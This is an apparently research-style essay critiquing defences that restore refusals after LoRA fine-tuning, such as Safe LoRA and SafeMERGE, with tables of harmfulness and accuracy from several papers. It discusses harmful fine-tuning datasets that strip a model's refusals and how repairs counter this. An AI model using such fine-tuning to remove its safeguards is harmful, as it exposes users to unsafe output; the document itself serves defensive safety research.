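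The hint is stronger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because training on PureBad raised its chat quality score from 5.18 to 5.85. Safe LoRA then lowered harmfulness from 4.64 to 1.10, the same as before fine-tuning, but it also lowered chat quality to 5.05. If C removed only what was harmful, we might expect the model to keep some of its gain in chat quality.

Shrinkage could also explain why it made so little difference whether Hsu and colleagues built V from the base model or from a harmfully fine-tuned copy. Both versions of C may reduce the update to almost nothing.

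It also changes how to interpret the distance they used to justify repairing every module after PureBad. They took a large distance between ΔW and CΔW as a sign of training in an unsafe direction. But if CΔW is close to zero, that distance is roughly the size of ΔW, so a large distance may show only that training on PureBad produced larger updates.

To test whether multiplying by C is any better than deleting the update, one can set ΔW to zero in exactly the modules that Safe LoRA flags and measure safety and task performance again. If the results match Safe LoRA's, multiplying by C has no added benefit. If deletion makes task performance worse and safety no better, multiplying by C preserves a useful part of the update.

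Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published control in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful examples and compared two repairs. The first was a projection in the style of Safe LoRA. The second kept the update's direction but scaled it down to the size the projection had produced. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, models repaired by projection refused 88–96% of harmful prompts in one setting and 80–94% in another, while models repaired by scaling alone refused only 48–78% and 28–70%. Projecting onto random directions also did much worse than using V.

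So the direction of the remaining update matters, at least against ordinary attacks. But scaling worked as well as projection against two attacks designed to withstand a different weight-repair method. In one of those cases, only 8% of the update's size remained.

The experiment rules out the simplest version of the shrinkage explanation, but deletion might still work as well as the projection. A scaled-down harmful update still points in the harmful direction, and even a small amount of it may weaken refusals. The projection could therefore do better than scaling down just by removing that direction, even if the rest of the update has no useful effect. Deleting the updates in every module would restore the original model, which refused 92–96% of the same kind of prompts, so the projection could improve on deletion's safety only slightly. Any advantage over deletion would have to appear in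 task performance, which cannot be tested with a model trained only on harmful examples.

In an independent audit, *Acceptance Cards*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose checking whether the improvement from any defence of this kind is statistically reliable, holds for new content, comes from the claimed type of mechanism and transfers to other tasks. On Gemma-2-2B-it, Safe LoRA failed all four checks when the audit classified its mechanism strictly, and still failed three when the audit counted it as shrinkage. Shrinkage therefore seems to describe what the method does to the weights better than its official description does, though the audit covers one small model. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the failures, since an earlier version of the audit, *A Minimum Acceptance Standard for Safe Fine-Tuning Defense Evaluations*, used Hsu and colleagues' own projection code.

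SafeMERGE uses C only to select modules, so these doubts don't apply to how it repairs them, but they do apply to its comparison with Safe LoRA. If Safe LoRA nearly deletes the flagged updates, the comparison is between doing that and keeping 70–80% of each update while adding some of a safe model's update.

### Could the score work anyway?

The similarity score might pick out damaged modules even if it doesn't measure what its designers intended. Harmful changes to the weights might tend to produce low scores for some other reason.

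The formula suggests one such reason. Suppose a module has 100 output directions, and σ² is 10 for one of them and 1 for the other 99. An update spread evenly over all 100 has 1% of its energy in the strong direction and scores 0.77. If that share rises to 5%, with the rest still spread evenly, the score falls to 0.59, and it stays below 0.7 until the share reaches about 36%. Over a wide range, then, a low score means the update overlaps with the main alignment direction more than chance would predict. This is close to the opposite of moving away from V, but it would be a sensible warning sign if the strongest directions of V carry safety, which is a separate question.

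The lack of a sign may also matter less in practice. Few people fine-tune on data that would strengthen refusals, so most updates that overlap heavily with the alignment directions may weaken refusals. If so, a test that ignores sign would produce few false alarms.

There is also some experimental support. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, repairing the seven modules with the lowest similarity scores, out of 64, reduced harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.30. The summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Those seven modules evidently had a large influence on refusals. But the experiment didn't test repairing seven other modules, so it doesn't show that the similarity score was needed to find them.

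A direct test of the score is to repair one module at a time and measure how much safety returns. If the score works, the modules with the lowest scores should tend to contribute the most, and repairing them together should restore more safety than repairing the same number chosen at random. The relationship should also hold after correcting each module's score for its random baseline. Otherwise, the score might be identifying modules that matter for refusals in any fine-tune of that model, in which case a fixed list of modules would work just as well without scoring the update.

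## Is the difference between aligned and base weights a safety direction?

The similarity score relies on the assumption that the alignment difference V represents safety, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that V also includes the instruction tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. During chat training, a model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it, to use a certain format and tone, and to stop when the reply is complete. It also learns to refuse harmful requests, and subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights doesn't separate that change from the others.

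The amount of safety in V also depends on how well the developer aligned the model. Djuhera and colleagues warn against merging with instruct models because some, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, are not very safe. But their own V also comes from instruct models, so the warning applies to it too. Hsu and colleagues had to repair more modules in Llama-3 than in Llama-2. They think this is because Llama-3's alignment is weaker, which makes its V less effective.

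### Evidence that V carries safety

Safe LoRA's best evidence that V, the difference between aligned and base weights, is a safety direction is that it worked about as well when a harmfully fine-tuned copy of the chat model replaced the base model. That copy should still follow instructions and use the chat format, so subtracting its weights from the aligned model's should leave mostly the differences related to safety. The similar results therefore suggest that the instruction-following part of V contributes little to the method's performance.

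However, Hsu and colleagues ran this comparison on a model trained only on harmful data, and both versions may have repaired the model just by shrinking the update. A better test would train on an ordinary task and check whether the two versions flag the same modules and preserve task performance equally well.

Djuhera and colleagues compared two ways to build V for Qwen-2, one "using the base model" and the other using a model they safety-tuned on 500 examples. They report that most of the LoRA projections were identical, and that the differences mainly affected the scale of the threshold τ. But they don't say which model the safety-tuned one replaced, and the meaning of the result depends on that.

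If the model with the safety update replaced the instruct model, the new V is the old one plus that update, so similar results are unsurprising and are little evidence of what V contains. If it replaced the base model, the new V contains only the safety update, and the agreement would be strong evidence that the usual V works as a safety reference. The remark about τ fits the second reading better, because a rank-8 safety update changes only eight output directions. Similarity scores would therefore be much lower, and τ would have to be lower too.

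The passage then calls an off-the-shelf instruct model "not sufficient", although the main experiments use one to build V. Perhaps "not sufficient" refers to the source of the weights for merging. The passage is too unclear to count as evidence for either view.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more directly that V is a safety direction. When they moved a Llama-2 model's weights along V, it stayed safe over a wide range, but it quickly became unsafe when they moved the weights along the direction of a harmful fine-tune. Harmful updates were also nearly orthogonal to V, with an average cosine of 0.0006. The researchers conclude that updates along V are safe and updates orthogonal to it are dangerous.

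The conclusion goes further than the evidence. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal, so a cosine of 0.0006 doesn't distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned on benign data, but their table of cosines compares V only with harmful and random directions. Random directions are nearly orthogonal to V too, yet earlier work that they cite found that a model stays safe when its weights move a moderate distance in a random direction.

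Their defence, AsFT, adds a penalty during fine-tuning for the part of the update that lies outside V. Across training sets with between zero and 20% harmful examples, the average share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat was 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.8% with Safe LoRA and 4.1% with AsFT. Task accuracy was 83.3%, 81.0% and 83.8%, respectively. This is a good result, but it doesn't establish that V is the reason. AsFT uses the exact projection that Safe LoRA replaces with C, so if V has full rank, nothing lies outside it and the penalty is zero. If numerical error or low rank makes the penalty positive, it may work partly by keeping the update small. Testing an equally strong penalty based on a random matrix would help distinguish these explanations.

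### Testing the directions of V

The most thorough test of V is by Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They used the base and aligned versions of five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They fine-tuned all the weights of each aligned model on three datasets:

- Useful: 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA.
- Harmful: 4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails.
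- Contaminated: a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful pairs.

For each module, they ranked the output directions of V by how strongly alignment training had changed them. They then either kept only the part of the fine-tuning update that lies in the top k directions or removed that part. Both operations are true projections, unlike Safe LoRA's matrix C, so they don't shrink the part of the update they keep.

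The experiment had two controls. One used k of V's directions chosen at random, and the other used the top k directions of a random matrix. If V's top directions are specific to safety, the results for harmful and useful updates should differ with those directions but not with random ones.

The first measurement was the energy kept, which is the share of an update's squared size that survives the projection. For both useful and harmful updates, it rose linearly with the number of directions, so a quarter of the directions kept about a quarter of the energy. V's top directions kept no more than random ones, so neither kind of training had concentrated its changes where alignment training had.

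The effects on behaviour were less even. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions, using the random-matrix control. It reports accuracy on GSM8K for the maths fine-tune and harmfulness on AdvBench for the harmful fine-tune. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Accuracy, aligned → fine-tuned | Top quarter of V | Random quarter | Harmfulness, aligned → fine-tuned | Top quarter of V | Random quarter |
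|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions of V amplify both useful and harmful learning. They think that any change to the weights along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that the directions have no special connection to safety.

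The two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger models, V's top directions have a clear advantage over random directions only for harmful learning. In Llama-2, they preserve 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. They also preserve four points of the ten-point gain in maths, compared with three for random directions. V could therefore contain somewhat more about safety than about maths, but these results don't prove that it is specific to safety, because differences of a point or so in accuracy could easily be noise and the two scales are hard to compare.

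Even so, the result is evidence against Safe LoRA's explanation. If updates do harm by moving away from V, keeping only the part within V's main directions should make a harmful fine-tune safer than keeping a random part of the same size. Instead, it made all five models more harmful.

Safe LoRA may restore refusals simply because it keeps very little of the update. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the top 1% of directions in Llama-2, harmfulness was 1.81, close to the aligned model's 1.74, and random directions gave about the same result. However, in Lee and colleagues' control experiment, a projection based on V restored refusals much better than one onto random directions. The two teams used different models and training setups, and it is not clear which difference matters.

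### Can projection remove the harmful part?

The contaminated fine-tune, which combines a useful task and some harmful examples in the same update, is closer to what a fine-tuning provider might face. Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of this update that lies in V's top directions. This worked worse than removing random directions, because harmfulness fell about as fast but maths accuracy fell faster.

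Their published figures for this data seem to show the opposite operation, keeping the top directions, because the scores approach those of the fine-tuned model as the number of directions grows. These figures support the same conclusion. With half of the directions, Llama-2 scored 25% on maths and 2.15 for harmfulness, compared with 20% and 1.74 for the aligned model and 30% and 3.08 for the full fine-tune. This is a favourable trade, since it preserved half of the maths gain and about 30% of the added harm, but V contributed nothing to it, because directions from a random matrix gave the same scores.

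Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether safety might lie in some other set of directions. For each update, they found the smallest set of directions that holds a chosen share of its energy, and compared these sets between updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets, with k₁ and k₂ directions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

This is 0 if the sets are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. For random sets in d dimensions, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d.

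If safety had a shared subspace, the weight updates from alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap strongly, since one adds safety and the other removes it. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance predicts, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the main results, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most.

This is weaker evidence than the projection tests. The useful and harmful fine-tunes started from the same aligned weights and used the same training recipe, while the developers produced V in a much longer process. The shared starting point could make the two fine-tunes look alike even if a safety subspace exists.

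The other checks support the main finding. It held for a Llama-3.2 1B model that Ponkshe and colleagues had safety-tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. When they projected one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, they found no layer where safety and learning separate cleanly. General knowledge scores stayed stable, and the projected models rarely refused harmless prompts, so neither lost ability nor excessive refusal explains the harmfulness scores.

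### Choosing modules is a different task

These experiments undermine the use of projection as a filter, which is how Safe LoRA repairs modules. SafeMERGE uses V only to select which modules to repair, so the objection applies to its selection step but not to the repair itself.

The finding by Ponkshe and colleagues applies only indirectly to SafeMERGE's selection of modules, because they compared directions within modules and SafeMERGE has to compare modules with one another. V, the difference between aligned and base weights, could be a poor filter inside every module and still give lower scores to the modules that fine-tuning damaged most.

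The energy measurement is the greater concern for SafeMERGE. If an update's energy is spread evenly over the directions of V, it gets the same similarity score as a random update in that module. Useful and harmful updates would then get the same scores, and the selection would depend on V alone. LoRA updates may be spread less evenly than the full fine-tunes in these experiments, and a little extra energy in the few strongest directions can change the score noticeably. Scoring the maths and harmful fine-tunes of the same model with SafeMERGE's formula would show whether it flags different modules for the two.

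SafeMERGE mainly repairs models fine-tuned on harmless tasks such as maths, where the same update teaches the task and weakens refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues report accuracy for the maths fine-tune and harmfulness for the harmful one. They don't report the most relevant measurement, which is how harmful the maths fine-tune became when they kept or removed V's directions. That would also show whether V can be used to locate the kind of damage SafeMERGE is meant to repair.

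### Is safety more separable when trained alone?

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained instruct models to refuse, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA training on this data alone cut the success rate of attacks in the WildJailbreak benchmark from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same data lowered the attack success rate further, but MMLU fell to 9.3%.

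To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the eight main input directions of each safety update with the eight main input directions of the original weight matrix. They measured similarity as the largest cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. In the modules with the most overlap, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA training on finance or code overlapped more with the original weights than safety training did, and it did more damage to general abilities.

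A similarity below 0.1 is close to chance. Between two sets of eight random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine would typically be about 0.04, and the highest value across a couple of hundred modules would be about 0.06. So the update from LoRA safety training seems to lie mostly outside the model's main directions, as an unrelated update would. The contrast with full fine-tuning is more informative than the low figure.

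The two papers can both be right, because Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the model's existing weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare safety and alignment updates with later fine-tuning updates. A safety update could lie outside the model's main directions and still share directions with a later maths update.

In SafeMERGE, the result mainly supports the repair step. The safe model is also a LoRA fine-tune on refusals, so adding part of its update should do little damage to general abilities. The result does not support the usual V, which comes from the developer's full post-training. If full safety training overlaps strongly with the main weights, V probably mixes safety with many other changes.

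### Would a different reference be better?

Ponkshe and colleagues also built V from safety training alone, by fine-tuning base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails and subtracting the base weights. The results were similar. In Llama-2, keeping the top half of these directions gave 5.8% on maths and a harmfulness score of 3.70, compared with 4.2% and 3.68 for random directions. Here, the safety update and the useful one overlapped more than any other pair.

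But the safety tuning had barely worked. It lowered Llama-2's harmfulness from 4.27 to 3.54, still far above the chat model's 1.74. Harmful fine-tuning then raised it only to 3.84, which left little room for any projection to make a difference. This result is evidence against a V built from weak safety training, but it is weaker evidence about one built from a model that refuses reliably.

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection to using any single reference. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, they conclude that no fixed direction can repair every adapter. They trained pairs of LoRA adapters for fields such as medicine and law, using only the field's data for one adapter in each pair and mixing in safety examples for the other. The difference between the two is the correction that makes the first adapter safe. Although an adapter and its own safe version shared some structure,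 corrections for different fields pointed in almost unrelated directions.

That conclusion may be too strong, because very different weight changes can produce similar refusals. SafeMERGE adds the same safety update to maths and biomedical fine-tunes and makes both safer. Their adapters also started from base models, which had no refusal behaviour to preserve, so the corrections had to add safety from scratch. But the finding suggests that an update's similarity to one safety update is an unreliable measure of its safety.

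Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) look for safety in a model's activations instead of its weights. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, they use sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They pick the features that differ most between safe and unsafe replies and build a safety subspace from the corresponding directions. LoRA training that started from this subspace gave Gemma-2-9B a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning.

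Wang and colleagues argue that concepts overlap too much in ordinary activations for a simple difference to recover the whole safety subspace. Their proof compares the autoencoder with a method that finds only one direction, so it doesn't show that a many-dimensional V would fail. They also use the subspace for safety training, not to select modules for repair. Using the subspace in SafeMERGE would require safe and unsafe examples and a trained autoencoder for each model. It would also require a different score, because the autoencoder's directions describe the inputs of q_proj and v_proj, while the current score accounts only for their outputs.

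The easiest alternative to obtain is the safe model's own update, ΔW_s, which SafeMERGE users already have. It comes from safety training alone, and the resulting model refuses reliably, unlike the safety-tuned models of Ponkshe and colleagues. The threshold would have to change, since a random update to a query projection with 4,096 outputs would score at most about 0.04 against a rank-8 reference. A fair comparison would therefore merge the same number of modules using each reference, then measure harmfulness and task accuracy. If ΔW_s and V do equally well, the chat training in V is harmless for this purpose. If a random reference does just as well, neither ΔW_s nor V is a safety direction.

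## How much safety comes back, and does the selection deserve the credit?

SafeMERGE makes fine-tuned models considerably safer with almost no loss in task performance, regardless of what its similarity score measures. Djuhera and colleagues tested it on the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model separately on GSM8K, PubMedQA and three sets of telecommunications questions (TeleData, TeleQnA and TSpecLLM), giving 20 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they measured harmfulness on DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

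The SafeMERGE paper compares its method with Safe LoRA, RESTA, a full merge with the instruct model, and SafeInstruct. SafeInstruct mixes harmful prompts with safe answers into the fine-tuning data, so it acts during training rather than afterwards. The table gives four of the 20 combinations. Each cell shows the harmfulness rate on DirectHarm, then task accuracy, both in percent.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
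|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, maths | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 12.5 / 77.4 | 11.9 / 74.2 | 15.1 / 77.9 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 5.0 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 72.6 | 12.2 / 71.2 | 5.8 / 57.1 | 10.7 / 71.4 | 8.1 / 72.2 |
| Qwen-2, maths | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 13.7 / 72.7 | 18.8 / 60.7 | 22.3 / 74.4 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Llama-2, TeleData | 5.0 / 29.0 | 36.7 / 38.7 | 8.5 / 38.7 | 8.7 / 30.1 | 10.2 / 37.3 | 6.9 / 38.5 |

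SafeMERGE had the lowest DirectHarm rate of the five defences in 18 of the 20 combinations and tied for the lowest in another. In the remaining one, Llama-2 on PubMedQA, RESTA was safer (5.8% against 8.1%) but removed nearly everything the model had learned about the task. SafeMERGE's accuracy was never more than 0.7 points below the fine-tuned model's.

After SafeMERGE, Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models always had lower harmfulness rates than their original instruct versions, while Llama-2 always had a higher one. Llama-2 started out much safer than the others, so it had more safety to lose.

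Chance can't explain the large falls in harmfulness, but it could explain many of the leads over rival methods. DirectHarm has 400 prompts, so a measured rate of 8.8% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. Djuhera and colleagues also sampled the replies at temperature 1, which adds randomness, and report no error bars. For Llama-2 on TeleQnA, the gap between 5.9% for selective merging and 6.4% for merging with the instruct model is too small to show that either method is safer.

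A second judge, ShieldGemma-9B, gave rates for the maths and medical models within 1.3 points of Llama-Guard's, so the results don't depend on a quirk of Llama-Guard. But both judges are classifiers of similar size that take one request and one reply as input, so they may well make the same mistakes.

SafeInstruct used far fewer safety examples than SafeMERGE in the TSpecLLM telecom test. Djuhera and colleagues added only ten to TSpecLLM, compared with 2,500 to TeleData and 1,000 to TeleQnA, while SafeMERGE's safe model had 1,000 for every task. Even with ten examples, SafeInstruct lowered Llama-2's DirectHarm rate on TSpecLLM from 12.9% to 7.5%, against 6.3% for SafeMERGE. In the maths experiments, adding more safety examples made SafeInstruct steadily safer.

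### Safe LoRA's record and the independent reruns

In its original tests, Safe LoRA worked well on Llama models and less well on Gemma. After Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, it failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful prompts, and Safe LoRA cut this to 6.7%. When the training data mixed dialogue summaries with harmful examples, Safe LoRA cut the rate from 20.6% to 10.3% for Llama-3 and from 93.3% to 32.4% for Gemma. Gemma's summary score also fell, from 49.95% to 46.49%.

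Three other groups have since rerun one or both methods as baselines for their own. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, used dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples mixed in. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used instruction-following data with 5% unsafe examples. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on four harmless classification and question-answering tasks. Theirs seems to be the only independent test of SafeMERGE.

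The first two groups counted replies without a refusal, while the third used a judge model, so the percentages below are comparable only within a row.

| Rerun | Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5.2 | 25.3 | 8.6 | – |
| Ao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 | – |
| Ao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 6.6 | 23.5 | 9.4 | – |
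| Ao and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 9.3 | 70.5 | 33.6 | – |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.7 | 60.6 | 62.1 | – |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 2.5 | 48.9 | 4.0 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.4 | 47.5 | 40.6 | 37.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 43.4 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 42.0 |

Safe LoRA helped in seven of the eight cases, but by widely varying amounts. SafeMERGE recovered about 80% of the lost safety in the larger Qwen model and all of it in the smaller one, while average task accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned models. This result supports SafeMERGE's main claim, and it comes from researchers with no reason to favor it, since their own method did better (33.8% and 32.0%).

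The rerun also suggests that SafeMERGE doesn't need careful tuning for each model. Wang and colleagues used default settings, though they gave the safe model 3,000 safety examples and built V from a safety-degraded reference model, which differs from the usual recipe. Their judge flagged more than a third of the aligned model's replies, so either the judge is much stricter than Llama-Guard or the prompts are harder to answer safely. The absolute rates are therefore hard to compare with those of Djuhera and colleagues.

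### Different ingredients

None of this shows that SafeMERGE works because it selects modules. RESTA subtracts a harmful update, and the other full merge adds weights from the instruct model, while SafeMERGE adds an update from a model trained specifically to refuse. If SafeMERGE does better, the reason may be that this update is better, rather than the selection.

The published figures allow a rough check. If the choice of model to merge in matters most, SafeMERGE's lead over merging with the instruct model should be largest where the safe model is much safer than the instruct model. The table uses DirectHarm rates and gives the leads in percentage points.

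| Model | Instruct model | Safe model | Difference | SafeMERGE's lead, maths | SafeMERGE's lead, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 11.3% | 6.3% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14.2% | 5.8% | 8.4 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-2 | 18.2% | 6.8% | 11.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 |

On maths, the lead grows with the difference between the two ingredients. On PubMedQA the pattern is less consistent, though Llama-2 still has the smallest lead and Qwen-2 the largest. Four models are too few to be sure, but the safe model alone seems enough to explain the safety advantage.

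SafeMERGE's advantage in accuracy is harder to explain this way, because merging in a safer model doesn't obviously protect maths skills. But the methods also use different merging weights. SafeMERGE takes an average that keeps 70–80% of the task update in each merged module. For both full merges, Djuhera and colleagues add the second model at half strength without scaling down the first. They found that SafeMERGE works best when the two weights add up to one, so the full merges may lose accuracy because of their weights rather than because they merge everything.

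Djuhera and colleagues' version of RESTA also differs from the original. Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted 30% of the fine-tuning changes, which is a density of 0.7 in the PEFT library, where density means the share of entries kept. Djuhera and colleagues tried densities between 0.1 and 0.5. They report that lower densities make the trade-off worse, so the original setting would probably have done better than the ones they tried. Still, RESTA also reduced performance in another group's tests. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-3B, failures to refuse fell from 60.6% to 5.2%, but the average score for following instructions fell from 83.0% to 66.5%.

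### Merging every module with the same safe model

A fair test of selection would hold the safe model fixed and change only which modules receive its update. The simplest comparison is with merging every module. SafeMERGE does this when the threshold τ is 1, a setting Djuhera and colleagues include in their threshold curves for Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2 on maths. As τ rises and more modules merge, the models become safer and less accurate.

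So full merging restores more safety than SafeMERGE but loses more accuracy. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), which merges a user's LoRA update with a separate safety update, reports a similar tradeoff. Its method removes the parts of the safety update that interfere with the task, without leaving any modules out. Some general-purpose merging methods gave slightly lower harmfulness than this method but lost more task accuracy. The user's update in that experiment contained little harm to begin with, so the comparison is mainly about accuracy.

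The threshold curves still lack an important comparison with a full merge at its own best mixing weight α. Each curve fixes α at 0.8 for the Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen-2, but the best α for a full merge is probably higher because a full merge changes more modules. For Llama-2, SafeMERGE replaces 20% of the task update in 28 of 64 modules, which would be 8.75% of the total if all the updates were the same size. A full merge with α = 0.91 would replace about the same amount, spread across all 64 modules.

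If that gentler full merge is as safe and accurate as SafeMERGE, selection adds nothing, and users could skip the base model, the matrix C and the threshold. Djuhera and colleagues varied α only with the threshold already set to 0.7 or 0.65. They showed that merging fewer modules beats merging all of them at the same strength, but not that selection beats a well-tuned full merge.

### Would any eight modules do?

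Merging as few as eight modules reduced harmfulness substantially in all three models. For Llama-2 at α = 0.8, merging eight modules replaces only about 2.5% of the total task update with the same share of the safety update.

One explanation is that the similarity score works, so the eight lowest-scoring modules are the ones that matter for safety. Another is that refusals are easy to restore, and a small change to almost any module would do it. The second is plausible because Lyu and colleagues showed that a safety prompt can restore many refusals without changing any weights. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* also tested a merged model layer by layer and found that most layers contributed something to its safety.

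The threshold curves don't show whether the recovered safety depends on which modules are merged or only on how many. They cover only one order of merging, from the lowest-scoring module upwards, and a curve could fall early in any order if the first few modules restore most of the refusals. Merging eight modules chosen at random would test this, but no one appears to have published this control for either SafeMERGE or Safe LoRA.

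Studies of other layer-selection methods show that the outcome is hard to guess:

- *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) used a diagnostic to choose three of seven groups of layers in a small network, then retrained only those to correct its errors. This improved the network, which seemed to confirm the diagnostic. But a test of all 35 possible choices placed its selection 11th, no better than chance. Choices that included the diagnostic's top-ranked group did correct more errors on average, so it had found something, just not the best set.
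- *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) chose which layers of Llama-3.2-1B to train with LoRA, and compared its similarity-based choice with the same number of random layers. Random selection already preserved the model's other abilities better than training every layer, and the similarity-based choice did better again.
- Wang and colleagues kept 70% of the layers in their safety adapter. Choosing them by how strongly the layers respond to harmful prompts gave fewer harmful replies than choosing at random, with similar accuracy. This is the closest of the three to SafeMERGE, but it tests a different score, one that looks at activations and not only at weights.

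In two of the three cases, the selected layers did better than randomly chosen ones. In the *Where to Adapt Matters* experiment, however, part of the benefit came simply from changing fewer layers. A SafeMERGE user who saw only the final result would credit all of the benefit to the score.

A selection may also work well because of the depth of the chosen layers. If the similarity score favours early or late layers, a rule such as "merge the first eight" might work as well without any scoring. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) ran this control on a method that restores a block of layers to their pretrained weights to make a model's replies more varied. Restoring the same number of early layers barely helped, and restoring late ones could lower quality, while the block chosen by the method gave the most variety in all three model families. This is good evidence for that method's selection,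 and the same experiment would take little compute to run on SafeMERGE.

There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight modules out of 64, too many to test, but a small random sample is enough. If SafeMERGE's selection were no better than random, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of being safer than all of 20 random sets. Each random set should contain the same number of query and value projections as SafeMERGE's, since the two types can have different baseline scores. The test requires 20 merges and 20 benchmark runs, but no new training.

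### Cosine similarity against distance

Djuhera and colleagues come closest to testing the selection when they compare cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, which measures how far ΔW is from CΔW. They argue that Euclidean distance does not separate how much a module has changed from whether it has changed in an unsafe direction.

| Model, after maths training | Selection | Maths accuracy | DirectHarm |
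|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | No merging | 78.2% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | Distance | 42.1% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | Cosine | 78.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2 | No merging | 70.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen-2 | Distance | 45.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-2 | Cosine | 72.9% | 8.2% |

The distance results are too low for poor module selection to explain, so the gap is not strong evidence that the cosine selects better. A poor choice of modules should at worst undo what fine-tuning taught, returning accuracy to its level before any maths training, which was 73.8% for Llama-3.1 and 58.4% for Qwen-2. With distance, accuracy fell 32 points below that level in Llama-3.1 and 13 points below it in Qwen-2.

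Flagging too many modules wouldn't explain the drop either. If the distance measure flagged all of them, the result would be a full merge, which keeps most of the maths update and adds a fraction of a refusal update. It is hard to see how that could destroy arithmetic the model already knew. Djuhera and colleagues don't explain the drop or report how many modules each measure flagged. Something else in those runs may have caused it, such as a different merging strength or answers in a format that the exact-match scoring missed. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence about which measure is better.

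A comparison by Ao and colleagues points the other way. They took Safe LoRA's approach of replacing ten modules with their projections, but chose the ten with a measure called E-DIEM:

E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min) / IQR × (d − mean of d)

Here d is the Euclidean distance between a module's update and its projection. The other terms, which describe the range, spread and average of the distances, are the same for every module in a model. E-DIEM therefore ranks modules in the same order as distance does, and the ten modules with the highest scores are the ten with the largest distances.

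Selecting layers by distance did slightly better than selecting them by Safe LoRA's cosine similarity on all four models. Llama-2 failed to refuse 6.7% of harmful prompts with distance and 8.6% with cosine. The rates were 6.2% and 9.4% for Llama-3.2-1B, 9.1% and 9.4% for Llama-3-8B, and 29.7% and 33.6% for Gemma-7B. Summary quality was similar or better with distance and showed no sign of collapse.

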